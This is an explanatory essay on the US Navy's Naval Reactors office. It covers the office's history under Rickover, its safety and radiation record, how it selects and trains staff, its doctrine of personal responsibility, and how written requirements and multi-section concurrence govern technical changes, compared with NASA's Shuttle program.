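# Naval Reactors and high-reliability organizations: how strong safety culture and strict formal controls work together

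## What Naval Reactors is and what its record shows

Naval Reactors (NR) is the US government office responsible for every reactor that powers an American warship, from initial design to disposal of the spent fuel. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, founded it in 1948. Its reactors have since run for more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). People who study dangerous work often return to NR because it combines two things that others often treat as alternatives. Its staff have an intense personal commitment to safety, and extensive written requirements, inspections and signatures bind everyone regardless of their commitment.

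### Origin

In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build the submarine reactors it wanted on its own. Rickover worked in the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels. He went with a few officers and civilians to the AEC's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor engineering, and came back arguing for a naval program. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside the bureau and put him in charge. By 1949 he had brought the AEC and the Navy to an agreement that let him run the work for both, according to the official overview from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the formal name for NR together with its laboratories, shipyards and schools. He could then answer, as an AEC official, requests he had made as a Navy officer.

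Rickover hired Westinghouse to develop a reactor cooled by pressurized water and General Electric to develop one cooled by liquid metal. The first submarine with the water-cooled plant, USS *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955, less than seven years after the branch opened. USS *Seawolf* followed in 1957 with the liquid-metal reactor. *Seawolf* ran successfully, but the experience favored water, and every later American nuclear warship has used it.

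Rickover had strong practical reasons to prevent accidents, whatever he believed about safety. In the foreword to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submariner who had worked with him recalls that the Navy's engineering branch tried to end his career by passing him over for promotion. In 1953 the Senate held up the whole list of new admirals until a special board promoted him. After that, his main protection came from Congress, outside the chain of command. The submariner adds that Rickover knew even a small nuclear accident would give his enemies an excuse to remove him and would set the project back badly.

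Rickover ran the office for a little over 33 years, until he was forced out in 1982 at age 82. An executive order of February 1, 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, set out NR's responsibilities so that they no longer depended on one man's standing with Congress.

### The office today

Under that law, NR is responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal. It also controls radiation protection and the selection, training and assignment of people. NR writes and enforces its own safety standards, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Naval reactors have no outside regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power reactors in the United States. NR is therefore designer, customer, supervisor and inspector at once, a combination that would look risky in most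 organizations.

The director still holds both a Navy post and a civilian one, as Rickover did. Admiral William Houston, who took over in January 2024, directs nuclear propulsion for the Navy and is a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that also looks after nuclear weapons.

Much of what outsiders know about NR's inner workings comes from NASA's (2003) benchmarking exchange with the Navy, and the numbers from that period are now old. Newer ones come from the program's 2025 overview, the 2027 budget request, a *Seapower* magazine article on the office's 75th anniversary, and *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a July 2026 tribute by the head of NNSA (Williams, 2026).

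| | 2003 | Latest official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 103 | 97 (December 2024); 96 in the 2027 budget request |
| Reactor-years of operation | over 5,400 | over 7,600 (December 2024) |
| Miles steamed on nuclear power | 128 million | over 179 million (July 2026) |
| Reactor cores brought into operation | 500 | 562 (75th anniversary) |
| Government staff | about 380 at headquarters | 246 posts on the Energy Department's budget |

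The last row does not compare like with like. The 246 are full-time posts at headquarters and at the laboratory field office, whose NR staff are stationed permanently at the site to inspect it. That figure excludes staff on the Navy side of NR, so the table does not show a cut from 380 to 246.

Naval Reactors has a small headquarters for what it controls. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which the contractor Fluor Marine Propulsion manages for the government, employs over 8,000 people at four sites. Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, do the research and design. The Kesselring Site in upstate New York runs a reactor on land for testing and training, and the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho receives and examines spent fuel. Roughly 70,000 more people work at six shipyards, two private and four owned by the Navy. Headquarters engineers make the major technical decisions for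 the laboratory and the shipyards and keep representatives on site to watch the work.

Official counts of the fleet differ slightly. The budget request lists 66 submarines and 11 aircraft carriers, while NR's radiation reports list 69 and 12 at the end of 2025. The second count probably includes ships whose reactors are already running but that the Navy has not yet accepted. The twelfth carrier, *John F. Kennedy*, was still on builder's trials in early 2026.

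### What the safety record covers

People usually shorten the record to "no reactor accidents, ever". Williams says more carefully that American vessels have had no reactor accident or radioactive release "that has harmed human health or the environment". Read strictly, that condition may apply to accidents as well as releases, so an accident that caused no such harm would not contradict the sentence.

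The claim also covers only reactor accidents, not the loss of ships. Two American nuclear submarines have sunk, USS *Thresher* in 1963 (discussed in its own section below) and USS *Scorpion* in 1968. NR counts neither as a reactor accident. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) describes repeated surveys of both wrecks, the latest in 1998. Survey teams found no sign that the fuel had leaked. They did find traces in the sediment of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal from the cooling water, at less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity.

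*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), NR's yearly report on the fleet and shipyards, provides a more exact test. The Energy Department must appoint an accident investigation board when a radiation event gives one person an external dose of 10 rem or more. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose; the federal limit for a nuclear worker is 5 rem a year.) No event in the program's history has met that criterion. This is a real achievement, and it helps that the criterion has stayed nearly constant for decades. But the threshold is high, and because it measures only dose, a bad mistake at a reactor's controls that exposed nobody would not meet it.

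NR tracks much smaller faults internally, but Mueller and colleagues explain that counting them would not help an outsider. As performance improved, NR kept widening its definition of a radiological "incident" to include smaller and smaller deficiencies, so counts from different years do not measure the same thing. Widening the definition is good practice for an organization that wants to learn, but it leaves the public with no trend line below the 10-rem threshold.

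NR's own staff compile these reports and its director approves them. Outside agencies have occasionally examined NR's record. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined radiation control at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine and judged the chance of unreported accidents extremely small. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, ended a 14-month review of NR's Energy Department sites and concluded that the laboratories measured and reported doses accurately. Both reviews are more than thirty years old. The Environmental Protection Agency has also surveyed American harbors, and its results agreed with the Navy's.

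Secrecy also means that outsiders can check doses and discharges far better than the condition of the reactors. The Navy classifies much of the detail of reactor design and fuel, and even the public table of radioactive waste leaves out spent fuel and other classified components.

### What the exposure figures show

The evidence on radiation doses is strong. NR adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before that became the binding federal limit. NR says nobody in the fleet or shipyards has exceeded the limit since 1969, which suggests that somebody did in the first two years. Since 1980 nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in any year. The combined dose in the fleet and shipyards was 340 rem in 2025, about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now runs 17 percent more nuclear ships and has about three times as many in overhaul. The average nuclear-trained sailor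 aboard ship received less than 3 percent of what an average American gets from natural sources. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) reports that the average at the Energy Department sites was 0.005 rem per person in 2025.

Discharges are also small. Since 1971, all the ships and their bases together have released less than 0.002 curie a year of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. However, in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), Houston told a Senate subcommittee that the program has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for inactive buildings that NR has to remove.

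The record on illness is more disputed. By the Navy's count, sailors and workers had filed about 1,900 claims for radiation injury up to 2022, and the authorities had granted 73. The Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. After Congress widened benefits in 2022 for veterans exposed to toxic substances, claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose sharply. In 2025 alone there were 1,640 claims and 128 awards. Starting in 2023, NR left new veterans' claims out of its table, saying the awards lacked scientific support.

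NR has an argument for excluding the disputed claims. Of the 2025 claims, 89 percent involved lifetime doses under 1 rem, and by the usual estimate 1 rem raises a person's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to about 20.04 percent. Nearly all the mortality studies of submariners and shipyard workers found no discernible link between dose and cancer deaths, though one found a slight rise in leukemia. The veterans' department also weighs factors other than dose. Still, NR compiles its own record and left a disputed category out of the table, which readers can see only because it put the excluded numbers in a footnote. An earlier footnote records that in 2020 NR found the veterans' data incomplete and added 73 missing claims, 43 of them successful. These footnotes are evidence of NR's candor, but they are also reasons not to rely on a single headline figure.

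Ordinary workplace injuries are rare as well. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, list 0.73 recordable cases per 200,000 hours at the laboratories and the Charleston training site, compared with 2.6 for American industry as a whole. They also report no work-related deaths at the Energy Department sites in 40 years. The injury comparison somewhat favors NR, since much laboratory work is done at a desk.

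These large numbers are weaker evidence about the risk of severe accidents than they appear to be. If something has never happened in 7,600 reactor-years, the standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 2,500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 97 reactors, that still allows an average of one accident every 26 years. The hardware also accounts for part of the record. Naval reactors are small and comparatively simple, and they settle after a disturbance without immediate action by the operators. NR chose that design, so the hardware partly reflects its caution, but a clean record alone doesn't show how much of the safety came from the machine, the people or the rules.

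### Culture, control and the question between them

*Safety culture* means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people in an organization treat danger when nobody is checking. The phrase spread after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when investigators used it to describe what had been missing there. A *formal control* is a written requirement, sign-off, inspection, examination or report that applies regardless of what the people involved believe. For example, a welder who stops because a joint looks wrong is acting from culture. Requiring every such joint to pass an X-ray is a control, and it catches mistakes by conscientious and careless welders alike.

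A *high-reliability organization* (HRO) does hazardous, complex work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers at Berkeley developed the idea in the 1980s by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. NR fits the definition, and NASA's team chose it as a high-reliability program for comparison.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. His *normal accident theory* holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that nobody has room to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because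 they add complexity. Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central rules, and he doubted that one organization could provide both. NR seems to be an attempt to provide both, and a later section covers the dispute over whether its record counts against Perrow.

NASA's 2003 findings could be cited selectively to support either culture or formal controls alone. The team reported that NR had built safety so thoroughly into everyone's ordinary work that it needed no separate safety office as such. The same summary also lists documented technical requirements, audits to verify them, and a rule that every affected technical manager must concur in a critical decision.

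NR alone cannot show whether conviction can replace formal checks or whether each needs the other, because it has always had both. The question matters to any organization whose people already take the danger seriously and may therefore feel that they don't need checks, including frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The useful evidence will come from examining NR's controls one at a time, and from places where either conviction or formal checks were weak or missing.

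## Choosing people and making each one answerable

Rickover preferred to hire people who had no habits from an earlier job to unlearn. At first he had to take naval engineers he already knew, but later he recruited new graduates, and Duncan lists only three exceptions. In a March 1954 speech to the Naval Postgraduate School, which the policy writer Charles Yang reprints in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*, Rickover said that older officers had usually fixed their habits of thought and struggled to accept new ones. NR's conviction comes partly from whom it hires and partly from what it does with them afterward, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributes.

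### Selection and schooling

A candidate for an engineering post at headquarters must have taken enough technical courses and earned good enough grades. Rickover thought he could learn little else from paper records, so he interviewed candidates. In the 1954 speech he rated service records only 40 to 50 percent effective for judging an officer, because they showed how well a man had done his assigned job but not whether he was preparing for a harder one. Of about 40 officers who had recently applied for one program, 17 came to Washington and five were accepted. Rickover and his staff spent about 100 hours interviewing for each college graduate he hired. He claimed that about 60 percent of his choices worked out and thought 20 percent would be very good in industry, but he did not explain how he got either figure.

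NASA found in 2003 that three senior engineers interview each headquarters candidate before the director does. Officers who want to run reactors at sea go through much the same process. Around 1980, each of their three interviewers had the candidate's college record and about 20 minutes, and used an office other than his own so that phone calls would not interrupt. Each interviewer then wrote an evaluation with a recommendation, so Rickover, the director at the time, had three separate written opinions before he met the candidate.

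Rickover's own interview was meant to test whether a person could take in an unexpected situation and answer a question straight. A candidate who proposed to repair a condenser pump by "leadership" did badly. One who answered a question about poor grades with "No excuse, sir" got a tirade, because the reply explained nothing. Anyone who defended an illogical position just to stand firm had to sit in another room and think again. Duncan estimated that about half the interviews were rough, and some of the questions were personal, such as which of an engaged couple had proposed.

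The submariner who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book thinks the interview's real purpose was dominance. He objects that nuclear engineering hardly ever came up, that staff had coached the candidates beforehand, and that the people Rickover rejected were as good as those he took. Duncan's account answers the first objection, since the three engineers had already covered technical ability, but it doesn't answer the last. The accuracy of Rickover's judgment remains unproven because the people he rejected never ran a naval reactor and can't be compared with those he accepted. The interview made the director personally answerable for every officer admitted, since he could not claim that a personnel department had chosen them. Houston told senators in April 2026 that he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself.

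In Duncan's description, new headquarters engineers then worked in Washington for six months to a year, taking a ten-week course during that time, before spending six months at the Bettis laboratory's reactor engineering school. There they took more than 560 hours of classes, about 25 hours a week, in subjects such as reactor physics, heat transfer and shielding. Each hour of lecture required two hours of outside work, for a total of close to 75 hours a week. Afterwards each student wrote to Rickover about what he had learned and how good the teachers were.

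Officers bound for the fleet spent six months in classrooms and six at a prototype, a working reactor on land, because Rickover did not accept simulators. About 10 percent failed, mostly for academic reasons, and he reviewed each case before anyone was dropped. Training on real reactors is costly and hard to replace. According to DVIDS's *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command*, the Navy's training unit in upstate New York recently resumed teaching students after a seven-and-a-half-year gap, once its reactor's refueling overhaul was complete.

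Headquarters engineers commit to five years. NR then assesses them and invites the best to stay, either as naval officers or as civil servants. *Technical Culture & Safety* (Mosquera, 2004), a set of slides from an NR official, lists the sequence: pick capable people, train them, test them early, and keep the ones who "walk the (safety) walk". Five years of watching someone work is much better evidence of character than any interview. Because of this selection, the remaining staff would look unusually committed even if the training had changed nobody's mind. NR's culture probably owes as much to selection as to persuasion, which is a problem for any organization that hopes to instill the same culture in its existing staff.

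### Rickover's doctrine of responsibility

In his best-known statement about responsibility, which Duncan traces to a 1961 congressional hearing on radiation safety, Rickover said that it can exist only in a single person. "You may share it with others," he added, "but your portion is not diminished." People who delegate responsibility still have it, as do people who deny it or fail to notice it. Rickover concluded that unless you can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible.

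In a 1979 article for a new federal magazine called *Management*, which Yang reprints in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, he wrote that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible." He was criticizing arrangements that let each party point to another as responsible, such as committees, extra layers of managers, and programs divided into parts with nobody in charge of the whole. His statement therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that responsibility can be shared without being reduced.

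Suppose a valve fails because an engineer chose the wrong metal and two superiors approved the choice. On Rickover's view, all three are fully answerable, and the superiors cannot excuse themselves by saying they left the matter to the engineer. The usual instinct is to divide the blame, which gives each of them a partial excuse. Rickover's view weighs most on the people at the top, because managers who cannot use delegation as a defense have to know the details. The article tells managers to attend to detail and to find simple, direct ways of learning what is going on.

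In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Admiral Hyman Rickover told a House subcommittee that his program could not have worked with one man responsible at the Atomic Energy Commission and another in the Navy, or with several admirals in charge of different phases. (Of the 111 typed pages he submitted, 88 were about training.) Within his office, he gave each project one officer who answered to him for all of it, and he kept that officer in place for four to seven years.

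He also wanted everyone to feel responsible for the whole program, and Mosquera's slides repeat both demands. Shared responsibility would be dangerous without a named person, because a duty that belongs to everyone is easy to leave to someone else. NR was quite strict about separating one person's job from another's. Its representative at a shipyard could tell the yard what was wrong but not how to fix it, since a yard that followed his instructions could claim he was responsible for the result.

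Rickover put unusual weight on choosing the right people, but he came to want their work checked too. His opinion of formal rules also seems to have changed. In 1954 he called rules "a substitute for rational thought", described relations with his contractors as completely informal, and said that having three men check the work of one was "systematic strangulation". By 1979 his principles included formal records and an independent check on his own work, because "Even the most dedicated individual makes mistakes." The change is not a complete reversal, since the 1954 speech was about inventing something new, when nobody yet knew enough to write good rules, and the 1979 article was about running programs in general. Still, according to Duncan, Rickover found in the years between, while building the first nuclear ships, that industry treated its own written standards as goals rather than requirements.

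### Arrangements behind the doctrine

Rickover never had secure tenure. From 1964 he needed reappointment every two years, and each renewal was harder to win. An executive order of February 1982 gave his successors more security. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) sets an eight-year term for the director, requires technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, allows a civilian to hold the post, and gives the director direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy. According to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), Congress restated in December 2025 that the order stays in force until changed by law.

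Eight years is long enough for a director to see many of his early decisions play out, which an officer on an ordinary tour of two or three years rarely does. The term does not fully protect him, because the two secretaries can end or extend it if they both agree. It also does not prevent delays in the handover between directors. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reports that Houston waited about six months for confirmation because a senator was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated policy.

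NASA counted 25 section heads who reported straight to the director in 2003, with no more than about two technical levels below them. Adding field offices and main contractors brought the number of direct reports to about 40. Conventional management theory allowed five or six, a limit Rickover ridiculed. The sections overlap on purpose. A problem with a pump, for example, would involve the section for that component, the section for the fluid system, the project officer for the ship, and perhaps the specialists in materials or reactor safety. Each answers for a particular technical area, and the director hears their disagreements. (Getting their agreement in writing is a formal control, which the next section covers.)

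The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for the whole program, so he needs reports that his subordinates have not filtered. In 2003 the heads of field offices, their technical assistants and the heads of the main contractors wrote to him every two weeks. Captains of nuclear ships wrote quarterly, or monthly while their ships were in maintenance. Field office heads and contractors also talked to him privately at least every two weeks. Each letter writer had to discuss the subject with the responsible engineers at headquarters, so those engineers knew what issues the letters raised.

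Rickover's version was stricter. Letters came weekly, and the head of a field office did not see his assistants' reports until they had signed them. He could comment or cross out a minor paragraph, but he could not change the wording, and the crossed-out text had to remain legible. Field representatives also telephoned on fixed days, even if they had nothing to report. Rickover suspected that the author of an empty report had not been looking.

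Long careers give engineers another reason to be careful, because someone who chooses a fix that lasts only three years may still be there when the ship comes back for overhaul. NASA reported that those who prepare, review or approve a technical decision must treat it as theirs for the rest of their careers. When Rickover left in 1982, the hundred most senior people had served an average of 15 years and the 20 division heads an average of 20. Houston calls the present arrangement a "career-for-life model", but he told senators that competing for qualified staff is increasingly difficult. If more people leave early, fewer will still be there to deal with the results of what they approved.

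The type of contract affects whether a company gains by cutting corners. In 2003 the companies that ran NR's two laboratories, and a third that bought its equipment, worked under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The government reimbursed their costs and paid a fee agreed in advance, with no incentive payments or bonuses, so a company earned nothing extra if a manager skipped a test to save time. Such contracts do not reward care either, and they give companies little reason to hold down costs, so NR's own engineers have to monitor both care and cost. NR's main component suppliers generally had fixed-price contracts, under which a company keeps whatever it saves. Because these suppliers can gain by cutting corners, NR depends more heavily on inspection.

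### Training on other people's accidents

"Success teaches us nothing; only failure teaches," Rickover said in 1954. Naval Reactors has had no reactor accident of its own to learn from, so it studies others, including those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and SL-1, a small Army reactor where an accident killed three men.

Naval Reactors also teaches its people about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, failed. From 1996 the Knolls laboratory ran a three-hour seminar on the accident for people throughout the naval program, and by May 15, 2003, it had held 143 sessions for more than 5,000 people. The instructors explained how the seal failed and what led up to the launch, then opened a structured discussion. They stressed that managers must seek out minority opinions, because people who disagree may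 not speak up on their own. The seminar drew partly on *The Challenger Launch Decision*, in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA came to accept damage to the seals as normal over successive launches.

*Challenger* suits NR's training better than Chernobyl because NASA's engineers, like NR's, were capable and cared about safety, and the accident still happened. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session of the training, three and a half months after NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*. NASA's team admired the training and counted how many people had taken it, but did not measure whether it changed their behavior.

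### Costs and dependence on one man

Rickover's methods were hard on people. The foreword calls his leadership "demeaning in the extreme" and lists invective and fear among his tools, although its author thinks that even his faults helped the work. Duncan is friendlier but still describes loud, abusive arguments and canceled family plans. Some people left exhausted and bitter, including some who were excellent at their jobs.

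Fear is a particular danger in hazardous work because it discourages people from reporting bad news. Rickover did tell his staff that a subordinate who always agreed with his superior was useless, and Duncan says that people could change Rickover's mind with technical evidence and enough time. The rules about fixed calls and unaltered letters also made it harder to stay silent, but they did not always work. In one case, minor problems had been building up, and everyone knew about some of them. Neither the representatives on site nor the engineers in Washington put them together, and a serious situation developed because a manager could not handle the work.

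The system also depended on Rickover personally, and he doubted that the program would succeed without his constant pressure. Between 16 and 20 people telephoned him on schedule every working day, new mail arrived every few hours, and he received papers even in the hospital. He refused to groom a successor, and the foreword claims that he removed each likely heir as soon as one emerged. Everyone under him answered to him, but he answered mainly to allies in Congress. The Navy later censured him for accepting gifts from a contractor. By the time the Navy secretary declined to reappoint him, he was the federal government's oldest full-time employee, according to The New York Review of Books.

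He appears to have been wrong about that. Naval reactors had run for only about 2,300 reactor-years when he left, so roughly 70 percent of the program's experience to date has come under his successors, still without a reactor accident by NR's account. Duncan points out that nearly all the senior staff were still there two years after Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over, but this is weaker evidence because Rickover had trained them. Rickover's interviews, reactor school and private letters continued. Because the order requires experience in naval nuclear propulsion, directors will normally have come up through the system they run. They will therefore know its standards well, but are unlikely to have learned to run reactors any other way.

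## Written requirements and the sign-off of changes

NR's engineers work from a large library of written requirements, and no engineer can change one alone. The managers of individual systems and components hold *technical authority* in their own areas, which means they own the requirements there. Nobody else may change a requirement or allow a departure from it, although the director has the final word.

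### How NR builds its requirements

NR's written requirements cover the design, construction, operation and maintenance of every reactor. For a new plant, NR starts with broad functional requirements, such as backups for the valves and pumps that safety depends on. More detailed documents then deal with materials and components, the methods engineers must use in safety calculations, and the steps of each test. NR writes the safety rules into the ordinary specifications instead of a single document, so engineers meet them during normal design work. The Navy classifies most of the requirements, and outsiders know much more about how NR changes them than about their content.

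NASA's 2003 team summed up the Navy's approach as "requirements and compliance", and added that the Navy takes both words in their narrowest and strictest sense. NR tries to limit its requirements to the minimum needed for safe operation and to write ones that people can meet. It can be strict only because the requirements are achievable. If a shipyard can't meet a rule, somebody has to grant an exception, and people who regularly see exceptions learn that the rule is negotiable. Too much protection can also be a problem. The first prototype reactor, in the early 1950s, had so many automatic safety interlocks that it could not run, so Rickover had some of them disabled.

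In 2003, NR denied waiver requests by default. When a request seemed reasonable, officials usually concluded that they had written the requirement too narrowly and broadened it for everyone instead of excusing one ship. This is more honest than keeping a rule on paper and ignoring it. But a broader rule may also be weaker, and many small, sensible adjustments could move a requirement far from where it started.

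A written record of why a requirement exists helps engineers judge whether to keep it. NR encourages its engineers to write "Why?" documents, which give the reasons for technical decisions, and it has kept its paper files from the early years. Suppose an engineer thinks a pipe is thicker than it needs to be. The file might show that someone in the 1960s chose the thickness to allow for corrosion, or only because the supplier stocked that size. Without the file, the engineer would have to guess, and might keep a useless rule or drop an important one.

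NR periodically re-evaluates its requirements and adds what it has learned from ships at sea, and each new reactor design starts from the updated set. By 2003 the requirements had been through 27 designs. NR also considers how much a rule demands of a crew. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began. NR allows only alarms that need a response from an operator, and the crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm that they can't clear.

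NR discourages change for its own sake. Designers must show a clear benefit before they depart from an existing design, and the same applies to changes in operating procedures. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told NASA that crews and workers must follow a procedure strictly. If conditions do not match it, they must stop until engineers have reworked it, rather than improvise or carry on.

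### One change from start to finish

This example is invented, but each step follows NASA's account of the process in 2003. Suppose a supplier stops making a temperature sensor used in the cooling systems of several submarines. Engineers at the Knolls laboratory find a replacement that fits the same socket but takes slightly longer to register a change in temperature.

The Knolls engineers write a recommendation to approve the new sensor, and specialists in all the related disciplines at the laboratory review it. Nobody at Knolls may ask headquarters beforehand whether it will agree. Otherwise the author could call a friend in Washington, find out which answer headquarters wanted, and recommend that, and NR would lose the laboratory's independent opinion.

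If a Knolls engineer thinks the new sensor is too slow, the letter making the recommendation has to include that view and explain why the laboratory did not adopt it. Because the objection concerns reactor safety, the laboratory's general manager must also hear it. The author then sends the letter to everyone with an interest in the matter at Knolls, the Bettis laboratory and headquarters.

All of this happens by letter. In 2003 NR did not allow official actions by email, and a telephone call counted only if someone wrote down what was said. Rickover said that "nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments," and he thought people notice weak arguments on the page that they overlook in conversation.

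At headquarters the letter goes to the *cognizant engineer*, who is responsible for that kind of component and works two levels below a section head. She asks other interested engineers for comments, consults more experienced colleagues, and often goes back to the laboratory several times. She then decides whether to approve the recommendation, approve it with comments, or reject it, and writes the reply herself. The decision therefore starts with the person closest to the technical detail, and more senior people have to respond to a definite proposal.

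She then circulates her reply inside headquarters as a "tissue". NR expects a tissue to be the engineer's best attempt at a final answer, not a draft. She lists the people who must give their *concurrence*, or written agreement, before the letter can go out, and separately lists those who only receive a copy. For the sensor, she might ask for concurrence from the fluid systems, electrical and reactor safety sections, and from the project officer for the submarines. Few letters need no concurrence.

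A weakness of this arrangement is that the author picks her own reviewers. Sending out copies partly makes up for this, because any recipient can point out that she has left a section, such as materials, off the list of reviewers and ask her to add it. Project officers are particularly responsible for looking for such gaps.

The director gets a pink copy at the same time, so he can read every letter when an engineer first writes it. If he has a question, the letter goes on hold until the author, usually with her section head, has resolved the question with him. He may also tell her to consult other disciplines.

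Each reviewing engineer must judge whether the action is satisfactory in their own discipline and whether it is suitable as a whole. If the materials engineer finds nothing wrong with the sensor's metal but sees that the new wiring would block access to a valve, he should refuse to concur, even though wiring isn't his specialty. If NR asked only about each reviewer's own discipline, every reviewer could sign off on a change without anyone considering whether it made sense as a whole.

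Suppose the reactor safety engineer objects because the safety calculations assume a faster sensor. She and the author first try to settle it themselves, and then their section heads try. If they still disagree, those who object write a dissent, and the director discusses the proposal and the dissent with them. He can decide at once or order more work, such as a test of the sensor's response time. Because the objectors write the dissent themselves, managers below the director cannot easily soften it.

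Suppose the director orders the test, and the results lead the author to approve the sensor only if crews set an alarm to a lower temperature. Because this is a change of substance, she must either point it out to everyone who has already concurred or circulate a new tissue with a new pink copy. Otherwise their signatures would be on a letter they had never read. The new setting also affects what crews see and do, so a section that includes experienced operators on shore duty must concur. NR may then try the procedure on one ship under controlled conditions before issuing it to other ships.

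Headquarters expects the laboratories and shipyards to raise any technical objection, even after it has sent its answer. NR can handle urgent equipment problems more quickly, without a formal technical letter, but it still keeps a written record and gets all the necessary reviews.

Half a dozen people can sign one letter, but under Rickover's doctrine the author remains fully responsible for it. Multiple signatures would be dangerous if the author relied on the reviewers to catch her mistakes while they assumed she had already checked. NR guards against this partly through the second question, which makes every reviewer consider the whole action, and partly through long careers, which keep people around to answer for what they signed.

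### A safety section without a veto

One of the 25 section heads in 2003 was the director of Reactor Safety and Analysis, who had no equipment or project to manage and so had little reason to trade safety against cost. The section reviews letters related to reactor safety and either concurs in them or receives a copy. It also tracks problems in civilian reactors and analyzes what could go wrong in NR's own, such as a reactor producing too much power or losing its cooling. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review these analyses for new designs.

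Like any other section, the safety section can refuse to concur, which sends the dispute up to the director, but it has no special power to block a letter. NR seems to reason that if the section had a veto, responsibility for safety would soon shift to it. An engineer under pressure could then leave the hard questions to the safety staff, expecting them to stop anything dangerous. Instead, the author and the other sections must each be satisfied that the action is safe for the reactor, the ship, the crew and the public. Mosquera likewise says in the slides that safety should be "not the main purview of an oversight group".

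NR has a section for reactor safety, so NASA's statement that NR needs no separate safety office is easy to misread. In 2003, each laboratory also had safety committees that reported to the general manager independently of the people doing the work. These committees commented on proposals but did not approve or reject them. If the engineers in charge turned down a comment, the general manager settled the disagreement.

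NR builds its safety checks into the route that every letter must take, rather than assigning safety to a separate office, and its inspectors later verify that ships and shipyards have complied. A project can't avoid these checks by ignoring the safety staff, and a budget cut to one office would not remove them. An organization that eliminated its safety office without adding similar checks would have fewer checks than before.

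### Goals and waivers in the Space Shuttle program

NASA's team found that its own Space Shuttle program used the word "requirement" differently, often for something closer to a goal. The Shuttle's requirements were difficult to meet, and in many cases NASA knew they were unachievable. Managers expected parts of the design to fall short, and the program manager signed a waiver for each departure. NASA's program and project managers had full authority over technical requirements, so the person who had to keep the Shuttle on schedule could also waive them.

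When a technical question came up, the program manager chaired a board that included the directors of engineering, mission operations, safety and flight crews. The directors could make recommendations and appeal to more senior managers if the program manager rejected them, but they could not veto a decision.

The team did not regard waivers as inherently careless. A difficult goal may push designers further than an achievable rule would. Each waiver was also supposed to include a thorough written case for accepting the remaining risk, which engineers and safety staff throughout the program would review. But safety then depends on the quality of every review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that Shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. Managers also justify waivers one at a time,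 so it is easy for nobody to ask whether all the waivers together are still acceptable.

NASA had more safety offices than NR, with safety managers for the agency, for the Shuttle and at the main space centers, and it ran an anonymous system for reporting concerns. NASA's team thought that NR's organization resembled the Shuttle program more than it resembled the Navy's program for preventing submarine flooding, where managers need approval from a chief engineer outside their own line. Both NR and the Shuttle program settled technical disputes largely within their own ranks. The more important difference was probably that a project officer at NR could not waive a requirement that belonged to a technical section.

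The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA. A fault on the Shuttle could become a disaster much faster than one on a naval reactor, and the Shuttle had far fewer operating hours behind it. It is also much easier to know which requirements are achievable after designing 27 versions of a machine. An organization working with a new technology may have to set some requirements before it knows whether anyone can meet them, and it may need something like waivers for a while.

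### Who should decide

After studying the naval programs, NASA's team described three models for making safety-critical decisions. In the "long table" model, the project manager decides, and others can appeal to higher managers but have no veto. The Shuttle program worked much like this. In the "round table" model, which comes closest to NR's process, the project manager is an equal participant, and anyone can refuse to concur and take the matter to the top. In the "triangle" model, three managers must all agree before work proceeds, although they can also appeal. The team suggested a triangle of the project manager, an independent technical authority and an independent safety authority for selected decisions, such as waivers and critical design choices.

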